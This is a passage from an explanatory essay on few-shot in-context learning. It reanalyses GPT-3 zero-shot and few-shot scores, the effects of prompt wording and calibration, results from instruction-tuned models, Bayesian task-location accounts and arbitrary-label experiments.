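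Other baselines in the suite look unreliable too. CB, in which the model judges whether a statement is true, false or neither, has only 56 questions. Seven of the eight zero-shot scores are below the one-third expected from guessing, and the smallest model scored 0.00. MultiRC, a reading test, has identical zero-shot and one-shot scores at all eight sizes, to every printed digit, which suggests that somebody copied one row into the other. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's MultiRC results through OpenAI's own interface. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap grows from 4.0 points at 13 billion parameters to 17.0 at 175 billion. Almost half of that increase arises because, without examples, the 175-billion model scored lower than the 13-billion one, 60.5% against 66.2%.

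One of the word-scrambling tasks moves letters from one end of a word to the other, so that "inevitably" becomes "lyinevitab". Without examples, the 760-million-parameter model recovered 285 of the 10,000 words. The next larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, recovered none, and it recovered at most one word in 10,000 on each of the other four scrambling tasks. With examples, it did better than the smaller model on all five. It seems much more likely that the larger model misinterpreted the instruction than that it was worse at the task itself. A zero-shot score depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends comparing several kinds of prompt before making claims about what a pretrained model can do.

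### Where growth looks most real

Of these results, the scrambled-word tasks are the most likely to show larger models learning something from the prompt that smaller ones couldn't. On the elicitation view, the examples bring out an ability acquired in pretraining, but it is hard to see where the models would have practised recovering words from cycled letters. Without examples, even GPT-3 gets between 2% and 9% on the four scrambling tasks that it can do at all. With a hundred examples it gets between 15% and 67%, and on all four tasks the gain is larger than in any smaller model. Brown and colleagues base their remark that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time" on this pattern. They add that the tasks are harder for a language model than they look, because it reads text in tokens that cover most of a word on average and has to work out the letters inside them.

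All of that supports the claim that the examples teach GPT-3 something, with the reservation that the instruction was misleading for symbol removal. It supports growth much less. In log-odds the gaps on all four tasks are close to flat from 6.7 billion parameters upwards:

| Task | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol removal | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Cycled letters | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Anagrams, first and last two letters fixed | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
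| Anagrams, first and last letter fixed | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The gain from a single example is just as steady. On symbol removal it is 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 at the three sizes. Below 6.7 billion parameters there is some growth. On the easier anagrams, the gap doubles from 0.9 in the smallest model to 1.8 at 6.7 billion. But examples help even the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. With them, it unscrambles 463 of 10,000 words with cycled letters, up from 62. If GPT-3 is learning the task from the prompt, a model 1,400 times smaller appears to be learning it too, though it does the task badly.

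A defender of the acquisition view could answer that 463 words in 10,000 might come from something shallower, such as seeing from the examples that the answer is one ordinary word made of roughly the same letters. That would raise a near-zero score slightly without any grasp of the rule. The published accuracies aren't enough to settle this, but the models' wrong answers might be.

The fifth scrambling task, in which the model has to write a reversed word forwards, also limits what one can claim for learning. The rule is simpler than those of the other four tasks, and a hundred examples make it clear. GPT-3 got only 0.44% right, so the examples did not help, either by making the task clear or by giving the model a chance to learn it. Tokenization may explain the failure, since it hides the letters, but it hides them in the other tasks as well.

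The analogy questions are a cleaner case of growth. Brown and colleagues collected 374 of them from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each question gives a pair of words, and the model has to choose which of five other pairs has the same relation. Guessing would score 20%, and the average college applicant scored 57%.

| Model size | Zero-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
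| 125M | 35.6 | 30.5 | −5.1 |
| 350M | 39.0 | 40.4 | 1.4 |
| 760M | 45.2 | 42.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.3B | 44.1 | 40.6 | −3.5 |
| 2.7B | 50.0 | 48.4 | −1.6 |
| 6.7B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 2.7 |
| 13B | 52.7 | 53.5 | 0.8 |
| 175B | 53.7 | 65.2 | 11.5 |

Up to 13 billion parameters the examples made no consistent difference, and four of the seven smaller models scored lower with them. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gained 11.5 points. With 374 questions, chance alone moves each score by about two and a half points, so the smaller models' gaps could all be noise, but GPT-3's almost certainly isn't. The choice of units doesn't matter much, because all the scores are far from both 0% and 100%. In log-odds the gap grows from 0.0 at 13 billion parameters to 0.5 at 175 billion, and the growth is just as clear after an allowance for guessing. The zero-shot scores rise fairly steadily and are well above chance,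 so there is no sign of a broken baseline.

So the few-shot advantage did grow, although the jump comes at the largest increase in model size in the series and may have been gradual over that range. Whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples is a separate question. One of the test questions requires knowing that being sanctimonious means showing hypocrisy, and twenty solved analogies about other words can't have taught it that.

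## Whether the zero-shot scores were set too low

The few-shot advantage is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, so a low zero-shot score widens it just as much as a high few-shot score does. On WiC the zero-shot scores were low because of a fault in the scoring. But a zero-shot score can also be low because the prompt, though it works as intended, is a poor way to ask. For translation, Brown and colleagues worded their prompts differently with and without examples. The zero-shot prompt was a question beginning "What is the English translation of", while the few-shot prompt put each French sentence before an equals sign and its translation after it. The published gap therefore combines the effect of the examples with the effect of the change in wording.

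A poor zero-shot prompt doesn't necessarily explain why the few-shot advantage grows with model size. If the prompt lowers every model's zero-shot score by ten points, the gap is ten points too wide at every size and still grows just as much. Explaining the growth requires either that the prompt lower large models' scores more than small models', or that something else limit small models' few-shot scores.

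### Translation with better prompts

Reynolds and McDonell tested the objection on French-to-English translation, using a dataset from the GPT-3 paper and two models that OpenAI offered online, Babbage and Curie. They reran OpenAI's own prompts and then tried two new ones. Their "simple colon" prompt puts "French:" and the French sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. Their "master translator" prompt gives the French sentence followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

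Neither prompt explains how to translate. Reynolds and McDonell argue that a good prompt should fit the desired answer and rule out others. They also point out that an instruction can be more compact than examples, since "translate French to English" applies to every French sentence, not just the ten in a set of solved pairs.

The table gives their BLEU scores. The first three rows are OpenAI's published scores for the models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which Reynolds and McDonell took to be Babbage and Curie. These come from a different BLEU program than the translation scores quoted earlier and are a point or two higher.

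| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts, published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompts, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With OpenAI's prompts, ten examples added 9.2 points on both Babbage and Curie, but with the colon prompt they added only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's prompt with ten.

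This is Reynolds and McDonell's main evidence that examples serve for task location. It is convincing for translation, where a prompt with just two language names and two colons did as well as ten examples. They report that similar changes could easily improve most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, particularly in question answering, but they give no scores for these improvements.

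Adding a single example to the colon prompt lowered its score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and attributed the drop to "contamination". The model treated the example as the beginning of a story that the new sentence continued, so some of the example's meaning ended up in the translation. A model can therefore take something from an example that the tester did not intend, though a longer list makes it clearer that the sentences are unrelated.

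### What the translation result leaves open

Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples through OpenAI's interface, and their ten-example scores are well below OpenAI's published 64-example scores of 36.4 and 38.3. Even with one example, their rerun of OpenAI's prompt scored seven to ten points below the published one-example results. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the interface or used settings it hadn't published. Either way, their experiment can't rule out that examples help again between the tenth and the sixty-fourth.

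They also probably had the sizes wrong. For its blog post *gpt3 model sizes*, the open-source research group EleutherAI ran OpenAI's models on tests from the GPT-3 paper and compared the scores with the published ones. On HellaSwag, Babbage got 54.5%, against 54.7% for the published model with 1.3 billion parameters and 67.4% for the one with 6.7 billion. Curie similarly matched the 6.7-billion model. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses these estimates. In the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user quotes OpenAI's own list of its models, which gives similar sizes of 1 billion for Babbage and 6.7 billion for Curie.

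Reynolds and McDonell didn't test the 175-billion-parameter model, whose result matters most for the growth of the gap. Müller and Laurent (2022) tested it on the same dataset in *Cedille*, a paper about a French language model. Their prompt was nearly the colon prompt, but with "French phrase" and "English phrase" in place of the bare language names. Without examples, Babbage scored 24.6, Curie 27.2 and the 175-billion-parameter model 27.7.

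These scores can be used in place of OpenAI's zero-shot scores. OpenAI's published few-shot score at 1.3 billion parameters is 31.1, so if Babbage is that size, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot is 6.5 points. At 175 billion parameters, the few-shot score is 39.2 and the gap is 11.5 points. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the gaps were 28.0 and 18.0 points. The better prompt makes the gap much smaller at both sizes, but the gap now widens with size instead of narrowing.

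This result is awkward for anyone who expects better prompts to remove the growth, but the calculation is rough. The scores come from different runs and different BLEU programs, and the result depends on the assumed model sizes. With the sizes Reynolds and McDonell assume, the same subtraction gives 10.3 points for Babbage, 9.4 for Curie and 11.5 for the largest model, which is hardly any growth. Small changes in wording also matter. Curie scored 33.3 with Reynolds and McDonell's prompt and 27.2 with Müller and Laurent's, although the prompts differ by little more than the word "phrase". Müller and Laurent warn that their zero-shot scores were very sensitive to such settings and are only a rough guide.

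### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would compare the best zero-shot prompt with the best few-shot prompt at every model size. Improving only one of the two is misleading, as Reynolds and McDonell's results show. The colon format raised Curie's ten-example score from 27.9 to 33.4. Comparing the new zero-shot score of 33.3 with the old ten-example score of 27.9 would have suggested that examples lower the score.

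Finding the best prompt takes effort and some questions with known answers, and the method that gets more of both has an advantage, as few-shot prompting did in OpenAI's tests. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from condensed matter physics, uses few-shot prompts so that scores depend less on how well the tester words the prompt. But in preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of working one out, so the benchmark's designers made sure that no example had the same answer as the question.

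Small models' few-shot scores may be too low for a similar reason. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 models a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked for the label of another. With four examples, the accuracy of the smallest model they used ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the examples and their order. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. After three positive examples and one negative, in that order, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. It also favoured words common in its training text.

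The same habit is another reason a single example can lower accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues added one example to a task with 14 topics, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. They found that such drops came from the model repeating the example's label.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean and removes it. They replace the review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". In one prompt with one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 then gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. For a real review, they divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and pick the label with the larger result. If a review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative". The method needs no solved questions beyond those in the prompt, and it also works when the prompt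 has none. Brown and colleagues made a related correction on a few multiple-choice tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran seven tasks on both the smallest and the 175-billion model. The average accuracies are:

| | Smallest model | 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| Eight examples | 48.9 | 70.3 |
| Gap | 10.0 | 27.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 47.8 | 57.6 |
| Eight examples, calibrated | 60.6 | 75.4 |
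| Gap, calibrated | 12.8 | 17.8 |

The gap between eight-shot and zero-shot scores is 17.9 points wider in the large model before calibration and 5.0 points wider after it. Calibration raised the large model's zero-shot score by 15.2 points and the small model's by 8.9. With eight examples, the small model gained more, 11.7 points to the large model's 5.0. So the uncalibrated scores exaggerated the growth in the few-shot advantage by understating what the large model could do without examples and what the small one could do with them.

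After calibration, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores was still wider in the large model on six of the seven tasks. Calibration removes a model's bias towards particular answers, but it doesn't find the best prompt or correct a misinterpreted request. On the film reviews, the 175-billion-parameter model's calibrated accuracy was 75.8% without examples and 94.7% with one, and a clearer zero-shot prompt might have closed some of that gap. The smallest model's size is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues give it as 2.7 billion parameters, which matches none of the four models in EleutherAI's comparison, so it may have been smaller.

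### Examples in instruction-tuned models

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, and in some tests of these models the few-shot advantage has disappeared. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 1,319 school mathematics word problems (GSM8K) and 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH). Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The few-shot prompts also included solved problems, usually eight, with the reasoning written out.

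Much of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from putting the answer where the scoring program would find it. Widely used programs took the last number in the output as the answer, but without examples, that number was often not the model's boxed answer. In one case the model correctly boxed 6 and the program took 12 as its answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores. They had earlier replaced the examples' questions and reasoning with "xxx" while keeping the closing phrase "So the answer is". Some of the benefit remained, and it disappeared when they removed that phrase too.

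With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues tried several methods of choosing examples, and zero-shot prompts did as well or better in most cases. The exceptions were weaker models. The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gained significantly from examples, and so did two older models with 7 billion, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. A newer Qwen model with only 1.5 billion did best without them. On the analogy questions used to test GPT-3, the largest model gained most from examples. Here the weakest models gained most, including older models that were larger than the newer Qwen.

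Cheng and colleagues think that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" made little difference, especially in the 72-billion model. But in their error analysis, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got 183 of the GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, and only 91 problems were in both groups. This could mean that the examples helped on some problems and misled the model on others, or only that any change to a prompt changes some of a model's answers.

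Examples still help with other tasks, up to a point. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models on sorting software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it must be). The models were given 0 to 160 examples, chosen because they shared distinctive words with the question. On the larger of the two datasets, four models, including GPT-4o, did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, got worse from the start, and with more than 20 examples it gave the same answer to everything or guessed.

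So a single fixed number of examples can't give a fair few-shot score for every model. With 160 examples, Tang and colleagues would have understated the scores of the four models that peaked early, and with five they would have understated Mistral-7B's. Similarly, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of whether models can detect deception, found that GPT-4o improved with examples at first but declined as more were added, while Llama 3.1 kept improving on two of the datasets.

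The difference from mathematics probably comes from what the prompt leaves out. A word problem states everything needed to solve it, but the line between functional and non-functional requirements is partly a convention, and examples show where that line is. Reynolds and McDonell allowed for this when they noted that some tasks are easiest to convey by example.

When the task is to find a pattern in the examples, the number of different examples matters. *MIR-Bench* (2025) compared prompts containing up to 2,048 different examples with prompts of the same length that repeated 16 examples. Four of the five models did better with different examples, and their advantage grew with prompt length. Since repetition makes the form of the task just as clear, those models must have used information in the additional examples. The gains still levelled off, which *MIR-Bench* attributes to distraction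 by too much information.

On mathematics problems, a bare instruction now gets from a model what once took eight examples, but this result fits both the elicitation view and the view that examples teach the model something new. Further training taught models to act on a plain request, which would close the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores by making the task easier to locate. It also gave them many more worked solutions to learn from. Cheng and colleagues suspect that examples stopped helping because strong models have already absorbed the kind of reasoning the examples demonstrate. If so, the examples may have been teaching Llama 2 something that newer models know from training.

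Instruction tuning also changes how models use examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues found, for instance, that it makes models less likely to follow flipped labels. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the base and tuned versions of the same models at several sizes, with and without examples. Cheng and colleagues used only tuned models, because in preliminary tests the base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction.

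## How better task location alone could widen the gap

Larger models may gain more from examples only because they are better at identifying which task a prompt calls for. With an exact version of this explanation, we can calculate how much the gap would grow even if no model ever learned a new task from a prompt.

### Weighing up tasks with Bayes' rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that a model in pretraining predicts the next word better if it works out what kind of text it is reading. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call the hidden pattern behind a document its latent concept. The patterns that matter here are latent tasks, such as giving a person's nationality. By the end of pretraining, the model has learned many of them,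 and it uses the text so far to tell which one applies.

A few-shot prompt works the same way on this account. Suppose the prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Both lines fit the task of giving nationalities much better than that of giving occupations, so GPT-3 favours "Polish" over "a physicist". It learned in pretraining that people have nationalities and that Curie was Polish.

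Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says how far each example should shift the model towards a task:

p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example n | task)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get actual probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every task and divides each result by the total. The prior, p(task), is the weight a task has before any examples. It depends on the instruction and on how common text of that kind was in pretraining. The other factors are the probabilities of the examples if that were the task. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions it would make under each task, weighted by the tasks' probabilities given the examples, which people often call the model's beliefs. The claim is only that the model predicts as if it weighted tasks this way, not that it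 stores a list of them.

Examples can't add a task in this formula. They only move weight between tasks that already have some.

A few-shot prompt doesn't look like ordinary text, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that few-shot prompting can still work when documents come from hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states). As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become the best possible, provided that each example favours the intended task over every rival strongly enough to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples. Longer examples meet this condition more easily because they contain more evidence. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, so model size doesn't appear in it.

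### Two models that know the same tasks

Size can matter if real models fall short of that ideal by different amounts. Suppose the intended task has a prior of 1% in both a small and a large model, and each example is r times as likely under that task as under its rivals. Both models get 80% of questions right once they have found the task, and none otherwise.

The odds on the intended task start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by r. If r is 1.5 in the small model, eight examples multiply the odds by 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which raises them to 25.6/99 = 0.259. The probability of the intended task is then 0.259/1.259 = 20.6%, and accuracy is 80% of that, or 16.5%. If r is 3 in the large model, eight examples multiply the odds by 6,561, which raises the probability to 98.5% and accuracy to 78.8%. Without examples, both models score 0.8%, so the few-shot gap is 15.7 points in the small model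 and 78.0 in the large one. The large model's gap is about five times as large, though neither model learned a new task and both are equally good at the intended task once they locate it.

The calculation assumes that a model gives each answer in proportion to the probability it assigns to it. If the model always gave its most probable answer, its accuracy would jump to 80% once the intended task became more probable than any other, so the growth could look even more sudden.

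Changing the prior has a different effect:

| Model | Prior | r | Zero-shot (%) | Eight examples (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Gets more from each example | 1% | 3 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Has a better first guess | 10% | 1.5 | 8.0 | 59.2 | 51.2 |
| Has both, with a clear instruction | 50% | 3 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

The third model gets no more out of each example than the small one, yet its gap is more than three times as wide. In log-odds, eight examples raise both models' belief by the same 3.2. So if larger GPT-3 models differed only in starting from better guesses, the log-odds gaps could stay roughly flat across the series, as they did on factual questions and scrambled words. Where the log-odds gap grew, as on three-digit subtraction, r would have to grow too, or something else would have to change. The fourth model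 is better at finding the task than the second, but its gap is only about half as wide because the instruction alone already goes a long way toward identifying the task.

The examples taught the large model nothing about how to do the task, but the skill of reading a prompt grew with size, since the small model would need 22 examples to become as confident as the large one is after eight. This doesn't quite fit the acquisition view either, because the small model also uses the examples, only less effectively.

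The number r also reflects knowledge of the task, not just skill at reading prompts, because it compares probabilities that the model learned in pretraining. "La mer = the sea" is strong evidence for translation only to a model that knows some French. A larger model could therefore have a higher r just because it knows more about each task. The example separates r from task knowledge by fixing accuracy at 80%, but in real models the two probably rise together.

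The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant over a prompt. On four-digit addition, GPT-3's odds of a right answer roughly doubled between one example and fifty, an r of about 1.02 per extra example. Since a single example was enough for two-digit addition, either later examples give much less evidence than the first because they repeat it, or they help in some way other than locating the task.

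### Which terms change with size

Xie and colleagues tested their account by training small transformers on an artificial dataset called GINC. It had 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from five hidden Markov models that each stood for a task. They then gave the transformers prompts with up to 64 examples. With 64 examples and the smallest vocabulary, the 4-layer transformer got 60.2% right, the 12-layer one 81.2% and the 16-layer one 84.7%.

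The networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted unseen documents equally well, so a clear difference in how well they used prompts would be good evidence of a gain in reading prompts alone. The larger one scored only 3.5 points higher, with margins of error of 7.1 and 3.4 points, and the difference vanished with the largest vocabulary, where they scored 98.4% and 98.1%. Design mattered more than size in this experiment, since an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 95.8% on the smallest vocabulary with about a quarter of the parameters of the largest transformer. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's design resembles a hidden Markov model.

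The four-layer network was also at a disadvantage. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that small networks hadn't finished learning when every size made the same number of passes through the data. They trained their own GPT-2-style networks on GINC, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million parameters, and gave each about the same amount of computation. The one-layer network made 80 passes through the data and the largest made five.

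They then fitted a formula with separate terms for the quantities that the two-model example runs together. After n examples, the probability of the right answer is:

p(n) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

Here ρ₊ is the prior of the intended task and ρ₋ is the prior of the other tasks. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a correct example under the intended task and the other tasks, respectively. K is the learning efficiency, which multiplies the number of examples, so if K is 2, each example counts as two. The ratio P₊/P₋ corresponds to r, and n examples multiply the odds by r^(Kn). K therefore lets a network update more or less strongly on its examples than Bayes' rule would with the same P₊ and P₋.

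The priors were noisy but roughly equal for the five tasks, as expected, because Arora and colleagues had made the tasks equally common. K rose when the examples were longer, and it rose more in the larger networks. So the change they report with size is in how efficiently the networks used the examples, rather than in the priors. This supports the idea that r, or something like it, grows with size. The result should be treated with some caution, though, because P₋ can't be observed directly. A steep curve can come from a high K or a low P₋, and the fitting procedure has to estimate how much each contributes.

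Networks with one or two layers showed no in-context learning, which fits the acquisition view better. The two-layer network predicted unseen documents almost as well as the three-layer one, with a loss (average prediction error) of 1.348 against 1.341. It had apparently learned nearly as much about the text, but it couldn't use examples. We can infer little about models the size of GPT-3 from a threshold between two and three layers, because they all have far more layers. But the result does show that a network can learn a lot about text and still be unable to locate a task from examples.

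The Bayesian formula fitted the curves well, but no better than three simple non-Bayesian formulas. Its typical error was 2.8% of the average probability, and theirs was 2.7%. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best. When they used the first 10%, it was best only for networks with three or four layers.

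Arora and colleagues also tried the formulas on seven instruction-tuned models from Google and Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that test common sense, the Bayesian formula fitted slightly worse than the other three for every model. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning about short passages, all four fitted almost equally well. They conclude that the Bayesian reading is compatible with how language models behave, but don't claim to have proved it.

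### Rules that a Bayesian learner can't break

Curves can't settle the matter, but an exact Bayesian learner must obey certain rules. If the examples are independent, their order shouldn't affect its beliefs, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four film reviews could change a GPT-3 model's accuracy considerably.

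Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a less obvious rule, the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives the probability of heads on the next toss. It then makes up 25 more tosses and is asked again. The made-up tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the average answer over many made-up continuations should equal the first answer. If the average drifts, the model is treating its own guesses as evidence.

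Falck and colleagues ran this test with flips of coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and invented records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and two sizes of GPT-3. The prompts stated that the data were independent. For each setting, they compared the drift over many continuations with that of a true Bayesian model.

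After 25 made-up tosses, most models stayed within the range the Bayesian model allows, with GPT-4 the main exception. After 100, more fell outside it. On the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

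They expected some drift because small errors can accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs, so they put more weight on the short continuations. The failures on the bell curve and the patient records came from short continuations, so accumulated error doesn't easily explain them.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian learners and measure how far off they are. They count the extra bits needed to encode the next symbol using the model's probabilities instead of the ideal ones. After 256 symbols of random 0s and 1s, the excess was 0.020 bits per symbol for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. Both are small, and the larger model is closer to the ideal.

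But few-shot prompts rarely contain 256 examples, and by then counting the symbols gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule. After four symbols, with the predictions averaged over different orders, the smaller model was closer to Bayes' rule, at 0.011 bits against 0.019 for the larger one. So these results don't show a steady gain from size at the lengths that matter most for few-shot prompts. Chlon and colleagues trace the sensitivity to order back to positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Small networks they trained without it gave the same prediction for every order.

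Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found larger errors when they asked models for explicit probabilities. In one test, they invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, and put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. After each experimental result, the model had to give the probability of each class. Five models answering without step-by-step reasoning soon made large errors, and ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal learner did, although the newer ones often ranked the right class first. The three newer models came close to the exact answers when they were allowed to reason.

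A model that reasons before answering is writing out Bayes' rule and doing the arithmetic, which doesn't show that it responds to a few-shot prompt the same way. GPT-3 answered without reasoning, so the errors models make without reasoning are more relevant here. Those errors suggest that a model may identify the right task but give it the wrong weight.

These results mean that the percentages for the two models are not forecasts for any real model. The argument about the gap still holds because it requires only that examples move a model towards the intended task, and move a larger model further. A model can do both while breaking Bayes' rule.

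### When the account could not be wrong

Dropping the exact rules makes the account less testable. Even with them, it can rule out very little. Falck and colleagues use a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which shows that any model whose probability for a sequence never depends on the order behaves like a Bayesian learner with some prior over some hidden causes. The theorem doesn't identify those causes, so a method that learned a rule from scratch but ignored order would also count as locating a hidden cause.

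If there are 20 kinds of input and each gets one of two labels, there are 2²⁰ ways to assign the labels, or about a million. If all of them count as latent tasks with equal priors, a model needs one example of each kind to find the right assignment, because examples of 19 kinds give it no information about the twentieth. Finding the task this way amounts to memorizing the mapping. If every new mapping counts as a latent task that the model already had, no experiment could show that it learned one.

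The priors can be just as flexible. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use a Bayesian formula to explain why larger models give up a familiar label sooner when the prompt uses another. In their example, the familiar label starts with a probability of 96.8%. Three examples with the new label reduce this to 9.1% if the prior is weak, and to 49.2% if it is ten times as strong. They argue that larger models have weaker priors because they spread probability over more labels, but they don't measure this. One could equally argue that larger models have stronger priors because they have learned more firmly what labels mean, so the same formula would also have fitted if larger models had been slower to change.

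The account becomes testable when someone fixes the tasks or the priors in advance. Xie and colleagues could do this in GINC because they had written the five tasks. When they gave a trained network prompts from five new hidden Markov models, in-context learning failed. The account predicts this failure for tasks outside the list, and the result could have been different. They also mention that a model that has learned general operations such as copying or reordering might combine familiar parts in new ways. This is plausible, but it makes the list longer, and anyone who relies on it should say beforehand which combinations count.

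Priors can also be tied to something measurable. If the intended task has a prior of 1% and r is 3, the task becomes more likely than not after five examples. With a prior of one in a million, it takes 13. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models pick up the structure of a network from a prompt, ties the prior to the structure's complexity. It fits each accuracy curve with terms for the model's initial scepticism about a structure, the strength of the evidence, and diminishing returns from similar examples. It proposes that scepticism should rise with complexity, so that complicated structures need longer prompts. A model that only copied recent tokens would not show that pattern. If the fitted scepticism didn't rise with complexity, the proposal would be wrong.

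Nobody can list the tasks in GPT-3's training text. Xie and colleagues say that in large datasets it is difficult even to check whether a particular task is present. The closest substitute for a task known to be absent is a mapping that the text is very unlikely to contain, which is one reason to test models with arbitrary labels.

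## Arbitrary labels: new names or new tasks

If a model learns from the examples in a few-shot prompt, randomizing their answers should lower its scores. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They put 16 solved examples in each prompt and replaced every answer with one picked at random from the possible answers, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by five points or less in nearly all of the six models they tested, which had 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

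Other changes to the examples did more damage. Replacing the input texts with random sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using unrelated English words as labels, with no consistent pairing, lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label from the text. Examples that contained only the inputs, or only the labels, helped little or not at all. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the answer format, and hardly used the pairing of inputs with labels.

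Min and colleagues conclude that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs and labels. The knowledge that "positive" goes with praise would then come from pretraining, a view they connect with Reynolds and McDonell's task location. They add that the models did learn if learning also includes adapting to a format and a set of answers. One weakness is that three of the models, when they predicted the label directly, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels couldn't have lowered their accuracy there.

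Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averages over many datasets hide large effects on single ones. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored as much as 80 points lower when all the example labels were wrong than when they were all right. A drop that large means the model followed the wrong labels. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that, on film reviews, large models do this more readily than small ones. Random labels are a milder change, because when there are only two labels to choose from, about half of the random ones are still right.

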